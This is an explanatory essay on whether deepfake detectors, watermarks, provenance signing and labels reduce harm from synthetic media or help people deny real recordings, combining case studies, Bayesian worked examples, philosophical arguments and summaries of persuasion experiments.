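# Does detecting synthetic media reduce its harm, or make real evidence easier to deny?

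## What synthetic media can do, and the tools meant to counter it

Synthetic media are images, audio or video generated or substantially altered with artificial intelligence. They do harm when people mistake a fake for a real recording. They can also do harm when no fake is involved, because once the public knows that convincing fakes exist, a person caught on a genuine recording can claim it is fake. Companies and governments have responded with software that tries to detect synthetic media and with schemes for marking and labelling it. Do these tools reduce the harm, or do they mainly give people more reasons to doubt what is real?

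In December 2025, a 17-year-old in Burkina Faso posted a video in which what looked like journalists reported that an unidentified colonel had seized power in France. It drew more than 12 million views after it reached Facebook, according to Euronews' *Paris taken by a coup* (2025). President Emmanuel Macron said Facebook had refused to remove it because it broke no rule, but the teenager deleted it himself once French reporters began to contact him, according to AFP's interview with him in Arab News, *Burkinabe teen behind viral French ‘coup’ video has no regrets* (2025). Nobody seems to have measured how many viewers believed it.

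In May, the Associated Press filmed Macron in the doorway of his plane in Hanoi as his wife's hands pushed him in the face. Before anyone had verified the video, a senior adviser suggested to reporters that it might be AI-generated, according to RTÉ's *In the age of AI, is doubt becoming a political strategy?* The Élysée, Macron's office, admitted that the footage was real once the agency had published it in full. The dates in NPR's *A video of the French president's wife shoving him went viral* (2025) place the admission one day after the filming. Claire Wardle, a misinformation researcher at Cornell University, told RTÉ that she could not tell whether the office was covering up or its staff could not believe what they saw.

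### The terms, and how easy the fakes are to make

Here a *deepfake* is synthetic media that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not say or do. The coup video showed invented reporters and an unnamed colonel, so it was synthetic media but not a deepfake. Clips in which Beyoncé or Pope Leo XIV praise Burkina Faso's military ruler, which Arab News also mentions, are deepfakes. A *cheapfake* is misleading media made without AI, by cutting, slowing, mislabelling or reusing real footage. A few weeks before Hanoi, social media users circulated real video of Macron on a train to Kyiv and claimed that a tissue on the table was a bag of cocaine. Even a perfect detector of synthetic media would not have flagged that clip, because the footage was real.

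Other sources define deepfakes differently, which affects any count of them. *Deepfake Defences* (2024), from the British communications regulator Ofcom, includes AI content that misrepresents "someone or something", so the coup video would qualify. *Deep Fakes* (2019), by the law professors Chesney and Citron, applies the term to all hyper-realistic digital falsification. President Biden's executive order on AI used the term "synthetic content", which, in the wording that the law firm Baker McKenzie quotes, included text.

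Making a deepfake used to take some work. Chesney and Citron describe a New York Times reporter who fed an early desktop program 1,861 images of himself and 1,023 of the actor Chris Pratt, and got a semi-realistic face swap. The Burkinabe teenager learned from a course on YouTube, began producing in earnest in October 2025 and had his 12 million views two months later. He earned seven euros from the video and now sells coaching at about ten euros an hour. Hany Farid, a professor who has spent his career building forensic tools, said in July 2026 that deepfakes were evading the tools he had created to spot them, according to Here & Now's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026). In October he estimated, in CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect*, that half of widely viewed internet content is fake. That is an expert's guess and not a count, but few dispute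 that the share is rising.

### The kinds of harm

The most familiar harm is *false belief*. In 2018 someone altered a photograph of Emma González, a survivor of the school shooting in Parkland, Florida, so that she appeared to tear up the US Constitution instead of a paper target. Chesney and Citron say many people believed it, though they give no figure. They say the damage was limited because the genuine picture was already in circulation, journalists were following the gun debate closely, and the fakes were poor. Better generators remove only the last of these protections. Fraud also relies on false belief, as when a scammer imitates a relative's voice to ask for money.

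Deepfakes can also make true evidence easier to deny. Chesney and Citron called this harm the *liar's dividend*, the benefit a person gets from falsely calling true evidence against them fake, in a paper posted in July 2018 and published in the California Law Review the following year. They considered it "different in kind" from the other harms they listed, because the liar denies something that did happen. A guilty person could fabricate a recording that contradicts the accusation, but that is risky. Denouncing the authentic recording as a deepfake takes almost no effort and works better the more the public has heard about deepfakes. The dividend therefore "flows, perversely, in proportion to success in educating the public". If that is right, warning people about fakes protects them from false belief but also helps liars. Chesney and Citron were making a prediction, and had no data on whether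 such denials persuade anyone.

Goldstein and Lohn (2024), in *Deepfakes, Elections, and Shrinking the Liar's Dividend*, point out that campaign staff, supporters or anonymous accounts can falsely deny a recording on a politician's behalf. A proxy attracts less attention than the politician would, but the politician loses less if the lie is exposed. The claim can also be vague, such as a remark that nobody knows what to trust these days. The Hanoi case fits this description fairly well, whatever the adviser actually believed, because he raised the possibility of AI while Macron spoke of the video as real.

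People can also disbelieve real evidence when nobody is lying. *General distrust* means lower belief in all recordings, including real ones, because people know that fakes exist. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026) recounts how Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small graves after strikes hit a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026. Some opposition accounts abroad immediately called it AI-generated, but later checks confirmed that it was authentic. The photograph did not incriminate the people who dismissed it, and they may well have believed what they wrote. Alimardani and Rigot also report that many Iranians doubted the danger of American and Israeli strikes in June 2025, and attribute this doubt to decades of official lying that AI then made worse. So distrust has older causes, which researchers have to separate out before they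 blame synthetic media.

Synthetic media can also cause harm without deceiving anyone. Pornographers were early users of the technology, and the word "deepfake" comes from videos that put celebrities' faces on other people's bodies. Ofcom describes the victims of sexual deepfakes as overwhelmingly women and girls. A viewer can know that a picture is synthetic and still use it to humiliate the woman it depicts, so a "made with AI" label does very little for her. A detector might help a platform find the image and take it down, but detection without removal does not repair the harm.

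These categories do not line up with Ofcom's, which sort deepfakes by whether their purpose is to demean, defraud or disinform. Fraud and disinformation depend on people believing something false, but a deepfake can demean someone without being believed. Ofcom's scheme does not cover the denial of real evidence, because that requires no deepfake.

### Four tools

A *detector* is software that examines a file and estimates whether it is synthetic. Developers typically train it on known fakes until it picks up patterns that separate them from real recordings, a method Ofcom lists among the options for platforms. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Palestinian And Jordanian Flags* (2026) describes running a clip of flags on top of the Eiffel Tower through an online tool in October 2026, which scored it 99.1% likely AI-generated. Such a score means the file resembles the fakes the tool learned from.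 Goldstein and Lohn report accuracies well over 90 percent on collections of known deepfakes, but add that detectors do worse on fakes made with new techniques and that forgers can mislead the software with edits people can't see. A low score therefore does not establish that a recording is real.

A *watermark* is a signal hidden in generated media that the generator's maker can later recognise. Google's is called SynthID. In the week the flag video circulated, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact found a SynthID watermark in a picture of fireworks at a protest that never took place (*Viral image of protesters waving Palestinian flags outside the Eiffel Tower*, 2026). A watermark is strong evidence that a file came from a particular company's tools, and it involves less guesswork than a detector's score. A file without a watermark may be a real photograph, may come from a generator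 that adds none, or may have lost its watermark. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno wrote in *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes* (2024) that technical protection against tampering "remains elusive".

*Provenance data* are a record, attached to a file, of how, when and with what tool someone made or edited it. The main open standard for signing these records cryptographically is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, and users see the result as Content Credentials. Goldstein and Lohn are attracted to the idea of a camera that signs each picture at the moment of capture, so that a photographer can prove a real image is real without waiting for someone to try to prove it fake. Of the four tools, only signed provenance directly addresses false denial. But the signature covers only the file's history, so a camera will sign a picture of a staged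 scene too. Every program and platform that handles the file also has to preserve the record, and most genuine recordings, including nearly everything bystanders film on ordinary phones, may have none.

A *label* is a notice to viewers that somebody made or altered an item with AI. The platform usually decides whether to show it, based on a watermark, provenance data, a detector or the uploader's own admission, so the label can be no more reliable than its source. Ofcom's *Deepfake Defences 2* (2025) groups labels with watermarks, provenance schemes and context notes as "attribution measures". Schiff and colleagues add that labels work only if viewers recognise them, understand them and trust whoever applied them. The absence of a label does not show whether a video is authentic, though viewers used to seeing labels may think it does.

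### Reading a detector's accuracy

Sensitivity and the false-positive rate are common measures of how good a detector is. Suppose a detector gives ten recordings a score between 0 and 1, where higher means more suspicious. The five synthetic recordings score 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.30, and the five real ones score 0.70, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. The user chooses a cut-off above which the detector marks a recording as synthetic. *Sensitivity* is the share of synthetic recordings that it marks as synthetic. A *false positive* is a real recording that it marks as synthetic, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of real recordings marked this way.

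| Cut-off | Sensitivity | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5 of 5 (100%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| 0.50 | 4 of 5 (80%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| 0.75 | 3 of 5 (60%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |

The *AUC* measures a detector's performance without choosing a cut-off. It is the chance that the detector scores a random fake as more suspicious than a random real item, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In this example, the fake has the higher score in 22 of the 25 possible pairs of a fake and a real recording, so the AUC is 22/25, or 0.88. But a newsroom or a platform has to choose a cut-off, which means one row of the table, and this detector catches every fake only by also marking two of the five real recordings. For the question of denial, the false-positive rate matters most, and the AUC alone does not show it. Each false positive gives a software verdict to somebody who wants to disown a true recording.

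### What "reduced harm" would have to mean

A detector can score well in a test without making anyone better off. To count as reducing harm, a tool must measurably change what people believe, how they vote, how often false denials succeed, or how much victims lose, compared with similar people, or the same place and time, without the tool. The number of labels a platform has applied does not meet this standard.

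Schiff and colleagues measured the harm by surveying more than 15,000 American adults between 2020 and 2022 about real political scandals. In one study, 44% of those who read about the scandal as text said they would not support the politician. Among people who also read the politician's false claim that the story was misinformation, the figure was between 32% and 34%. The gap of 10 to 12 points is the liar's dividend in that setting. Researchers could test whether a label or a detector's verdict helps by showing it to another group and seeing whether the gap closes.

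Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, a study with the University of Westminster, examined 112 false or misleading AI items that circulated between January 2025 and March 2026. The researchers rated 46 of them (41%) as having substantive potential to cause or contribute to specific harms, such as unrest or financial loss, and 66 as having little or none. These ratings are careful judgements about what the items could do, not observations of their effects. Because the sample was not representative, the 41% figure is not an estimate of how much AI misinformation is dangerous overall.

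Goldstein and Lohn distinguish scepticism from truth discernment, the ability to tell real from fake. If a warning lowered belief in fake videos from 50% to 40% and belief in real ones from 80% to 70%, viewers would be no better at telling the two apart, and liars would find it easier to dismiss real recordings as fake. Yet the warning would seem to work in a study that tested only fakes, so a fair test has to include real recordings.

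No single kind of evidence can do all of this, and each leaves something out.

| Kind of evidence | What it involves | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | Working out from stated assumptions when a false denial pays | Which conditions matter, and in which direction | How large any effect is |
| Controlled experiments | Showing different material to randomly chosen groups | That a fake, a denial or a label caused a change in answers | Whether the change lasts, or occurs outside a survey |
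| Accuracy tests | Running detectors on files of known origin | Sensitivity, false-positive rate and AUC on those files | Results on other files, or whether anyone heeds the verdict |
| Audits of deployed systems | Uploading marked files and recording what viewers see | Whether marks survive and labels appear | Whether labels change anyone's mind |
| Observation of elections | Collecting the synthetic items that surface in a campaign | What circulated, who made it, how far it spread | How people would have voted without it |
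| Reported cases | Reconstructing single events, such as Hanoi | That a harm can happen, and by what route | How often it happens |
| Administrative records | Counting complaints, police reports and losses | The scale and trend of reported harm | Unreported harm, or whether reporting itself has changed |

Only the experiments have a built-in comparison. Researchers cannot observe a France in which the coup video never appeared, so estimating its effect on the country requires combining an experiment on a few thousand survey respondents with a count of views, and acknowledging how different those two kinds of evidence are.

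## Theory: when a denial is believable and what a detector adds

When a politician calls a damaging clip fake, viewers have to decide how much to trust it. They can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, if they can estimate a few numbers. Nobody knows those numbers well, so the ones in this example are made up.

Let *q* be the share of fakes among damaging clips before anyone has commented on them. Suppose 1,900 such clips come out and 100 are fake, so *q* is about 5%. The people shown in the 100 fakes all deny them. Let *d* be the share of people shown in real clips who also deny them, and suppose that half do. That leaves 1,000 disputed clips, of which 900 are real and 100 are fake. The share of fakes among disputed clips, *p*, is 10%:

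*p* = *q* / (*q* + (1 − *q*)*d*)

The denial doubled the chance that the clip is fake, but only because half of the guilty people confessed. If they had all denied it, *d* would be 1, *p* would equal *q*, and the viewer would learn nothing from a denial. So a liar benefits less as lying becomes more common.

But even a worthless denial leaves the viewer with *q*, and a viewer who has heard a lot about deepfakes may set *q* far too high. Harris (2022) argues in *Real Fakes* that fakes can threaten knowledge even if none exist, as long as they probably do.

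How much doubt the liar needs depends on the audience. A voter who is 90% sure that a clip is real will probably act on it, but a juror in a criminal trial may not. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (Ali, 2026) treats the liar's dividend as an extension of an old courtroom tactic, the "some other dude did it" defence. The accused only has to create reasonable doubt, not prove that the recording is fake.

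### What a detector adds

Suppose someone now runs all 1,000 disputed clips through a detector. Its sensitivity, *s*, is 80% and its false-positive rate, *f*, is 10%. It flags 80 of the 100 fakes and 90 of the 900 real clips. So 90 of the 170 flagged clips, or 53%, are real. It passes 20 fakes and 810 real clips, so a clean result raises confidence that a clip is real from 90% to 97.6%. In general:

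chance that a flagged clip is fake = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

chance that a passed clip is real = (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*) / ((1 − *p*)(1 − *f*) + *p*(1 − *s*))

If only 1% of the disputed clips are fake, the same detector flags 8 of the 10 fakes and 99 of the 990 real clips, so about 93% of the flagged clips are real. With these error rates, a flagged clip is more likely fake than real only when *p* is above one in nine. A reporter who hears that a tool catches 80% of fakes and concludes that a flagged clip is 80% likely to be fake has ignored *p*, a mistake psychologists call base-rate neglect.

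Does such a detector help liars? Suppose two audiences both understand the arithmetic, but one accepts a clip if it is at least 80% likely to be real and the other requires at least 95%.

| Audience accepts a clip at | Detector | Real clips rejected, of 900 | Fakes accepted, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | No | 0 | 100 |
| 80% | Yes | 90 | 20 |
| 95% | No | 900 | 0 |
| 95% | Yes | 90 | 20 |

Without a detector, the lenient audience believes every clip, so no false denial works. With one, it rejects 80 fakes, but 90 guilty people can now falsely deny real clips and be believed. The strict audience believes no clip without a detector, so every false denial works. With one, it accepts 810 real clips, so those denials fail, but it also accepts 20 fakes. The same detector, with the same error rates, therefore makes false denials less likely to succeed before a jury but more likely to succeed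 before voters.

This assumes that people update their beliefs as the formula requires, which they may not. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, build a similar model but concede that voters mostly do not update this way, and suspect that more harm comes from people feeling free to disbelieve what is real than from people believing fakes.

### Trying several detectors

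Someone who wants to deny a real clip can run it through several detectors and publish only a result that labels it fake. If five detectors each have a false-positive rate of 10% and err independently, the chance that all five pass a real clip is 0.9^5, or 59%. The denier therefore has a 41% chance of getting at least one false positive.

If everyone shown in the 1,000 disputed clips did this, they would get a flag for nearly all of the 100 fakes and about 369 of the 900 real clips. A viewer who knew about the five attempts should then put the chance that a flagged clip is fake at 21%, compared with 47% after a single honest test. Viewers usually don't know how many attempts there were.

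Five detectors are much better than one if somebody publishes all the results. Under the same assumptions, a rule that flags a clip when at least three of the five detectors do would catch 94% of the fakes and wrongly flag fewer than 1% of the real clips. A newsroom that wants to protect real footage should therefore commit in advance to a set of detectors and a rule for combining their results.

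But in practice the errors are not independent, because developers often train on the same public collections of fakes and start from the same few image models. A dark, heavily compressed video can also confuse all their detectors at once. If five detectors made exactly the same mistakes, trying all five would give the denier no more than the original 10% chance, and a majority vote would be no better than one detector.

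Ali ran three open-source detectors on 2,000 real photographs from Flickr, and 20.7% of the photographs set off a false alarm from at least one detector. The detectors' separate error rates would give about 21% if their errors were independent, so in this test shared errors barely reduced the chances of a denier who needs only one false alarm. A denier has a more convincing story when two separate tools agree. Two detectors agreed on a false alarm for 33 photographs, almost twice the 19 or so expected for independent errors. The overlap is not too surprising, because the two detectors that produced nearly all the false alarms both build on an image model called SigLIP2.

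### What signing does to unsigned footage

Signed provenance data change the pool of clips that a viewer has to worry about. Suppose that no fake carries a valid signature, and let *a* be the share of real disputed clips that do. A signed clip is then certainly real, and denying it is hopeless. The unsigned clips consist of all the fakes and whatever real clips remain, so:

chance that an unsigned clip is fake = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*))

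If *p* is 10% and nobody signs, an unsigned clip has a 10% chance of being fake. If half of the real clips are signed, 100 of every 1,000 clips are fakes and 450 are unsigned real clips, so the chance rises to 18%. If 90% are signed, only 90 unsigned real clips remain and the chance is 53%. The formula is the same as for denials, with 1 − *a* in place of *d*, because admitting that a real clip is genuine, like signing it, removes it from the group that contains the fakes.

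A detector only partly offsets this. With *a* at 90%, the detector from the earlier example passes 20 fakes and 81 unsigned real clips, so an unsigned clip with a clean result is 80% likely to be real. Viewers would have put that probability at 90% before either tool existed.

Darapaneni and colleagues find the same pattern with different numbers. They assume that 30% of political recordings are synthetic, and that a detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of real ones. An unsigned recording that passes is 96% likely to be real if nobody signs, but 69% if nine in ten real recordings carry signatures. They consider this drop desirable, as "a price on not signing". That seems fair for a campaign that could have signed its own video and chose not to. But recordings that damage powerful people often come from someone else's phone, and a bystander whose phone cannot sign has no choice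 but to release a recording that is easier to doubt.

Much of the damage comes from using the wrong *a*. It might one day be 90% for press photographers and still be near zero for residents of a town like Minab, where the photograph of the graves was real. A viewer who knows this should still give an unsigned clip from such a place the 90% probability of being real that it had before, but one who has simply learned to expect signatures will distrust it. The share of signatures that survive until someone looks also matters. Ali found no C2PA data on any of the AI images collected from X, because the platform strips such data on upload. Darapaneni and colleagues describe coverage at the point of capture as low.

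The assumption that no fake is signed matters most in these early years. A forger could point a signing camera at a staged scene, or perhaps at a screen. If 1% of fakes were signed this way and half of real clips were signed, only one signed clip in 451 would be fake. But if only 1% of real clips were signed, there would be nine signed real clips for every signed fake, the same ratio as among all clips, so a signature wouldn't help the viewer tell real from fake.

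### Why people trusted recordings in the first place

In the arguments above, fakes weaken recordings as evidence. Don Fallis, a philosopher at Northeastern University, developed this idea most carefully in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020). He uses the philosopher Brian Skyrms's account of information, in which a signal carries information about an event to the extent that it changes the event's probability. Harris explains the argument with Fallis's example of the coral snake, whose coloured bands warn predators that it is venomous. Some harmless king snakes have very similar bands. The more of these king snakes there are, the less information the bands give a predator, even though the coral snakes have not changed.

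Video works the same way on this view. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 politicians have taken a bribe and that cameras caught 50 of them. While fakes are expensive, forgers make convincing bribery clips of 9 of the 900 honest politicians. A clip then raises the chance that a politician is guilty from 10% to 85% (50 out of 59). If fakes become cheap and forgers make clips of 90 honest politicians, a clip raises the chance only to 36%. On Skyrms's scale, which takes the logarithm of the factor by which the probability rises, the clip's information falls from about 3.1 bits to 1.8. The 50 genuine clips become weaker evidence even though nobody has altered them, and even if no viewer has believed a fake.

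Even when fakes are rare and a video is very probably real, a viewer may not know that it is. *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Knowledge from Videos* discusses the philosopher Duncan Pritchard's view that a belief is too risky to count as knowledge if it could easily have been false, even if that was very unlikely. For example, someone can be almost certain that their lottery ticket lost and still not know it. If that is right, a detector could raise the probability that a clip is real to 97.6%, and the viewer still wouldn't know that it is.

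Atencia-Linares and Artiga (2022), in *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*, accept that deepfakes may increase false signals but think Fallis overlooks why animal signals stay reliable. Faking often takes energy or brings risk, sender and receiver often want the same thing, and animals punish cheats. Bees keep visiting flowers even where many are decoys, as long as a wasted visit does them little harm and missing a real flower does them a lot. Mimics also need honest signals, since copying a signal that everyone ignores gains them nothing. This last point is a good reply to worries about forgers who want to be believed, but it does not work for the liar's dividend, because someone denying a real recording gains when people stop trusting video.

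*Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* (Rini, 2020) is more about testimony, meaning what people tell each other, than about video itself. Most knowledge of public events comes from testimony, and Rini argues that recordings keep it honest in two ways. First, they can correct it afterward. Richard Nixon denied for months in 1974 that he had known of the Watergate cover-up, and resigned within weeks of handing over a tape on which he ordered the CIA to interfere with the FBI's inquiry. Second, and more important in Rini's view, witnesses are more careful because somebody might have been recording, even if no recording exists.

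Rini fears a "backstop crisis", a public fight over a recording that ends with people realising that no recording can settle anything. Rini expects opinion to split along party lines, but which side wins hardly matters. After enough of these fights, recordings would become another form of testimony, only as credible as whoever supplied them, and people would have less reason to be truthful about events that a camera might have caught. Rini thinks detectors would not prevent this, because forgers adapt to them and corrections seldom reach as many people as the original fake.

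Rini considers the objection that people have known for decades that photographs can be doctored, and public life has survived. Rini answers partly that video has been backing up photographs all along. Rini also discusses Corey Lewandowski, Donald Trump's campaign manager, whom a reporter accused in 2016 of grabbing her arm. The campaign replied that no camera had caught it, and journalists then found two videos from different angles. The second angle was strong evidence because nobody could have faked a matching video overnight. Under Bayes' rule, an extra recording greatly raises the odds that an event happened only if a forger would find it hard to produce, so extra angles add little once forgers can make any angle on request.

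Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse*, rejects Rini's premise that a video lets us see an event for ourselves, without relying on the person who filmed it. Habgood-Coote replies that trust in recordings has always rested on social practices. A viewer of a news photograph relies on camera makers, photographers and editors to follow certain rules, much as someone reading a thermometer relies on the people who designed and maintain it. Readers can trust newspaper pictures because newspapers punish photographers who doctor them. Deceptive deepfakes break the rules, but so do misleading cuts and false captions. Deepfakes therefore make an imperfect practice somewhat worse without changing what kind of evidence video is.

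The history is the best part of Habgood-Coote's argument. In 1869, after the trial of a photographer who sold pictures of ghosts, a New York newspaper asked, "Who, henceforth, can trust the accuracy of a photograph?" Two years later Eugène Appert sold montages of atrocities by the Paris Commune, made by pasting the Communards' heads onto actors' bodies. Newspapers routinely touched up photographs by hand. Drawing on the historian Andie Tucher, Habgood-Coote argues that this changed because press photographers built a professional identity around accuracy and made "faker" an insult, not because cameras improved. He would therefore put less effort into detectors and more into norms against passing off fakes, closing deepfake forums and cutting off revenue from deepfake pornography.

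Other parts of the argument are weaker now. Habgood-Coote called most deepfakes "superbly janky" and stressed the skill needed to make a good one. That view is hard to maintain when a teenager can learn to fake a coup from a YouTube course. Press photographers also had editors who could sack them, and it is unclear who could discipline an anonymous account. But the basic reply still holds as fakes improve, because it never depended on people being able to spot them. Sorell (2022), in *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections*, likewise doubts that technical quality decides whether people believe a misleading video.

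Cavedon-Taylor (2025), in *Deepfakes and Democracy*, argues that the pessimists' predictions have already been tested. Convincing deepfakes exist, especially in audio, but he finds no evidence that they have swung elections. He argues that politics already contains so much spin and lying that deepfakes can hardly make it worse, and that they would do more damage to a more truthful politics. This counts against predictions that fakes will mislead voters. It counts much less against Rini's claim that the gravest danger was people ceasing to trust recordings, rather than believing fakes, because unchanged election results cannot show whether that has happened.

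Testing the three accounts requires other evidence. If Fallis is right, viewers who cannot tell real video from fake should believe real video less as fakes become more common, and believe it more again when signatures or good detectors separate the two. Rini's account implies that trust will drop sharply after public fights over particular recordings, and that testimony will then become more careless or dishonest, a change that would be very hard to measure. Habgood-Coote's implies that people will keep trusting sources that punish fakery, and that enforcing rules will do more than detection. Fallis and Habgood-Coote are closer to each other than either is to Rini, since both treat the loss as a matter of degree. An experiment could begin to separate them by showing the same real clip under the name of a newspaper and from an anonymous account, with and without a reminder that deepfakes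 exist.

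## Experiments on whether fake footage changes beliefs and votes

Most experiments on fake footage ask viewers whether they think the clip is authentic, whether they believe what it claims, and what they think of the person in it. These answers often don't change together.

### The early experiments

Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick of Loughborough University published one of the first experiments in 2020. They used a well-known video in which the comedian Jordan Peele made a synthetic Barack Obama insult Donald Trump. Some of their 2,005 British participants saw a four-second or 26-second clip that didn't reveal the video was fake, and the rest saw the full video, in which Peele reveals it. Vaccari and Chadwick then asked whether Obama had ever used the insult. About 15% of those who saw the four-second clip said yes, as did 16% of those who saw the longer clip and 17% of those who saw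 the full video. The clips therefore deceived no more people than the full video, but they left more people unsure. Between 35% and 37% of those who saw a clip answered "I don't know", compared with 27.5% of those who saw the full video. Every participant saw some version of the video, so it is unknown how many would have answered yes without seeing it.

Vaccari and Chadwick also reported that this uncertainty lowered trust in news on social media, by an estimated 0.015 points on a four-step scale. The link between doubt and distrust was only a correlation, because they could not randomly assign people to be unsure.

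Dobber, Metoui and colleagues (2020), in *Do (Microtargeted) Deepfakes Have Real Effects on Political Attitudes?*, tested whether a deepfake changes what people think of a politician. In October 2019 they showed 278 Dutch adults either a real television clip of a leading Christian Democrat or a five-second fake in which he appeared to joke, "as Christ would say: don't crucify me for it." On a seven-point scale, viewers of the real clip rated him 4.62 on average and viewers of the fake rated him 4.31, a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations, which researchers usually call small. The two groups' ratings of his party did not differ significantly.

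Dobber and colleagues wrote that the fake "can be improved upon" and compared the mouth to that of a ventriloquist's dummy. But of the 84 viewers who found it somewhat lacking in credibility, only 12 mentioned manipulation. Others gave reasons such as that no politician is credible. Almost three-quarters of the people who saw the fake had never heard of deepfakes, so the experiment tested a kind of audience that has largely disappeared.

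The deepfake's joke was meant to offend Christians, but the clearest fall in the politician's ratings was among viewers with no religion, from 4.62 to 4.15. Dobber and colleagues found the effect they had predicted only among devout Christians who had previously voted for the politician's party. The fourteen who saw the fake rated the politician 4.72 on average, and the ten who did not gave an average of 5.43. This difference would not have been statistically significant at the usual threshold if the test had also allowed for a rise. The result is weak evidence that targeting makes a deepfake more harmful, though people worried about targeted propaganda often have this sort of result in mind.

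*Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, by Barari, Lucas and Munger, compared a deepfake with the same lie in other forms, which neither of those experiments did. The researchers made new fakes with industry partners and a professional actor. According to Washington University in St. Louis' *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* (2024), 5,724 Americans scrolled through a Facebook-like feed of real stories about the Democratic primary in autumn 2020. Some feeds also contained an invented scandal about Elizabeth Warren, presented as a deepfake video, an audio clip, a text story or an openly acted skit. Others contained an ordinary attack ad or nothing extra.

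The video convinced 42% of its viewers that the invented scandal was real, about the same share as the audio (44%) and a few sentences of text (42%). The video also lowered opinions of Warren, but not significantly more than the audio, the text or the attack ad did.

In a second task, the same people tried to pick the fakes out of eight news clips. Only 21% correctly identified a fake clip of Hillary Clinton making an unremarkable point about a tax plan, while 89% identified one of Donald Trump announcing his resignation. Forgers therefore face a trade-off, because viewers find the most damaging claims hardest to believe. A good forger would look for something in between, such as a plausible but embarrassing remark, but few experiments have tested such clips.

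### Deepfakes against text and cheapfakes

The strongest evidence that fake video affects people more than other formats comes from Ireland. Murphy, Ching and colleagues (2025), in *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream*, asked a first-year undergraduate to make political deepfakes with whatever tools he could find online. They tested the deepfakes on 443 people, alongside the same invented stories as text and synthetic audio. According to Hedrih (2025), in *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters*, 6% of the people who read a fake story as text later said they remembered the event. The figure was 14% for home-made audio or video and 25% for a better video that the student made with a paid service.

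These false memories did not consistently correspond to changes in voting intentions. Hedrih reports that the paid-service video reduced willingness to vote for Simon Harris, Ireland's deputy prime minister, by 23%. The audio version reduced it by 31%, although it planted fewer false memories. The paper's abstract gives a smaller maximum, "up to 20%". Fakes about the opposition leader, Mary Lou McDonald, had no effect on voting intentions. Murphy and colleagues concluded that deepfakes were not consistently more effective than simple text.

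When asked, between 76% and 78% of participants correctly identified the false stories, but a third also called a true story false.

Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, reached a different conclusion about text. In an experiment with 2,085 people, fake videos of a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal substantially damaged an innocent politician's reputation, but text-only fakes did not. The videos worked equally well whether Dan made them with AI or with ordinary editing. Several other studies agree with Murphy and colleagues. Hameleers (2024), in *Cheap Versus Deep Manipulation*, ran two experiments and found neither cheapfakes nor deepfakes more credible than the same disinformation in text. Hameleers and van der Meer (2026), in *Beyond textual disinformation*, showed 982 Americans false claims about the war in Ukraine and the missing airliner MH370. Real video in a false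 context was more credible than text for the Ukraine claims but not for the airliner claims, and AI-generated still images had no general advantage.

These results might fit together if format affects credibility and reputation differently. Hameleers mostly measured whether people found the message believable, and Dan measured how they felt about its target. But Barari and colleagues measured both and found no significant advantage for video in either, so this cannot be the whole explanation. Dan's study also differed in using a fictitious politician. A written accusation may do little to make people dislike a stranger, while a video at least shows them the person.

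*Beyond Credibility* (Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler, 2025) offers the most detailed comparison of deepfakes with cheapfakes. In spring 2023, the study showed 802 Austrians one of four versions of a Facebook post about Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. The original post showed an interview in which she spoke about Christian values. The other three carried a caption claiming that she welcomed only Christian refugees from Ukraine. One of these kept the real video, one added sound spliced from her other interviews, and one was a deepfake that used a voice imitator and altered her lips. The study reports average responses on seven-point scales.

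| Version of the post | Credibility of the post | Belief that she favours Christian refugees | Opinion of her integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real video, accurate caption | 3.78 | 3.47 | 4.06 |
| Real video, false caption | 3.36 | 3.87 | 3.85 |
| Spliced sound, false caption | 3.28 | 4.25 | 3.75 |
| Deepfake, false caption | 2.73 | 4.01 | 3.54 |

(The paper prints 2.37 for the deepfake's credibility, but its reported confidence intervals imply 2.73, so two digits have probably changed places.)

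Viewers found the deepfake by far the least credible version, but they believed its claim more than people who saw the real post did. The spliced version increased belief at least as much. This is not too surprising, because von der Leyen really does say in the spliced audio that Christian refugees are welcome, so viewers had some genuine evidence. Weikmann and colleagues also tested three broader false statements about the EU and found no effect on any of them.

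The deepfake was the only version that lowered opinions of von der Leyen significantly below those of people who saw the real post. But scores fell by only 0.1 or 0.2 from one version to the next, and the gap between the deepfake and the spliced version was not significant. Until a larger experiment finds a difference, the safer reading is that cheapfakes have much of the same effect as deepfakes.

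### Damage without belief

*Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (Hameleers, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern over several days. According to Petrova's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (2026), the researchers surveyed more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands three times within a week in 2021. Participants saw either a genuine political address or a fake. In the American fake, Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic congresswoman, appeared to sympathise with the rioters who had broken into the Capitol. In the Dutch one, Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, appeared to give an extreme speech against foreign influence.

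Viewers in both countries rated the fakes far less believable than the real speeches, but their opinions of Pelosi and Buma still fell. Opinions fell most among people who had supported the politicians, since those who disliked them already had low opinions of them. The Pelosi video did not make Americans more favourable to the riot. By the last survey, five days after the first, opinions of both politicians had largely recovered.

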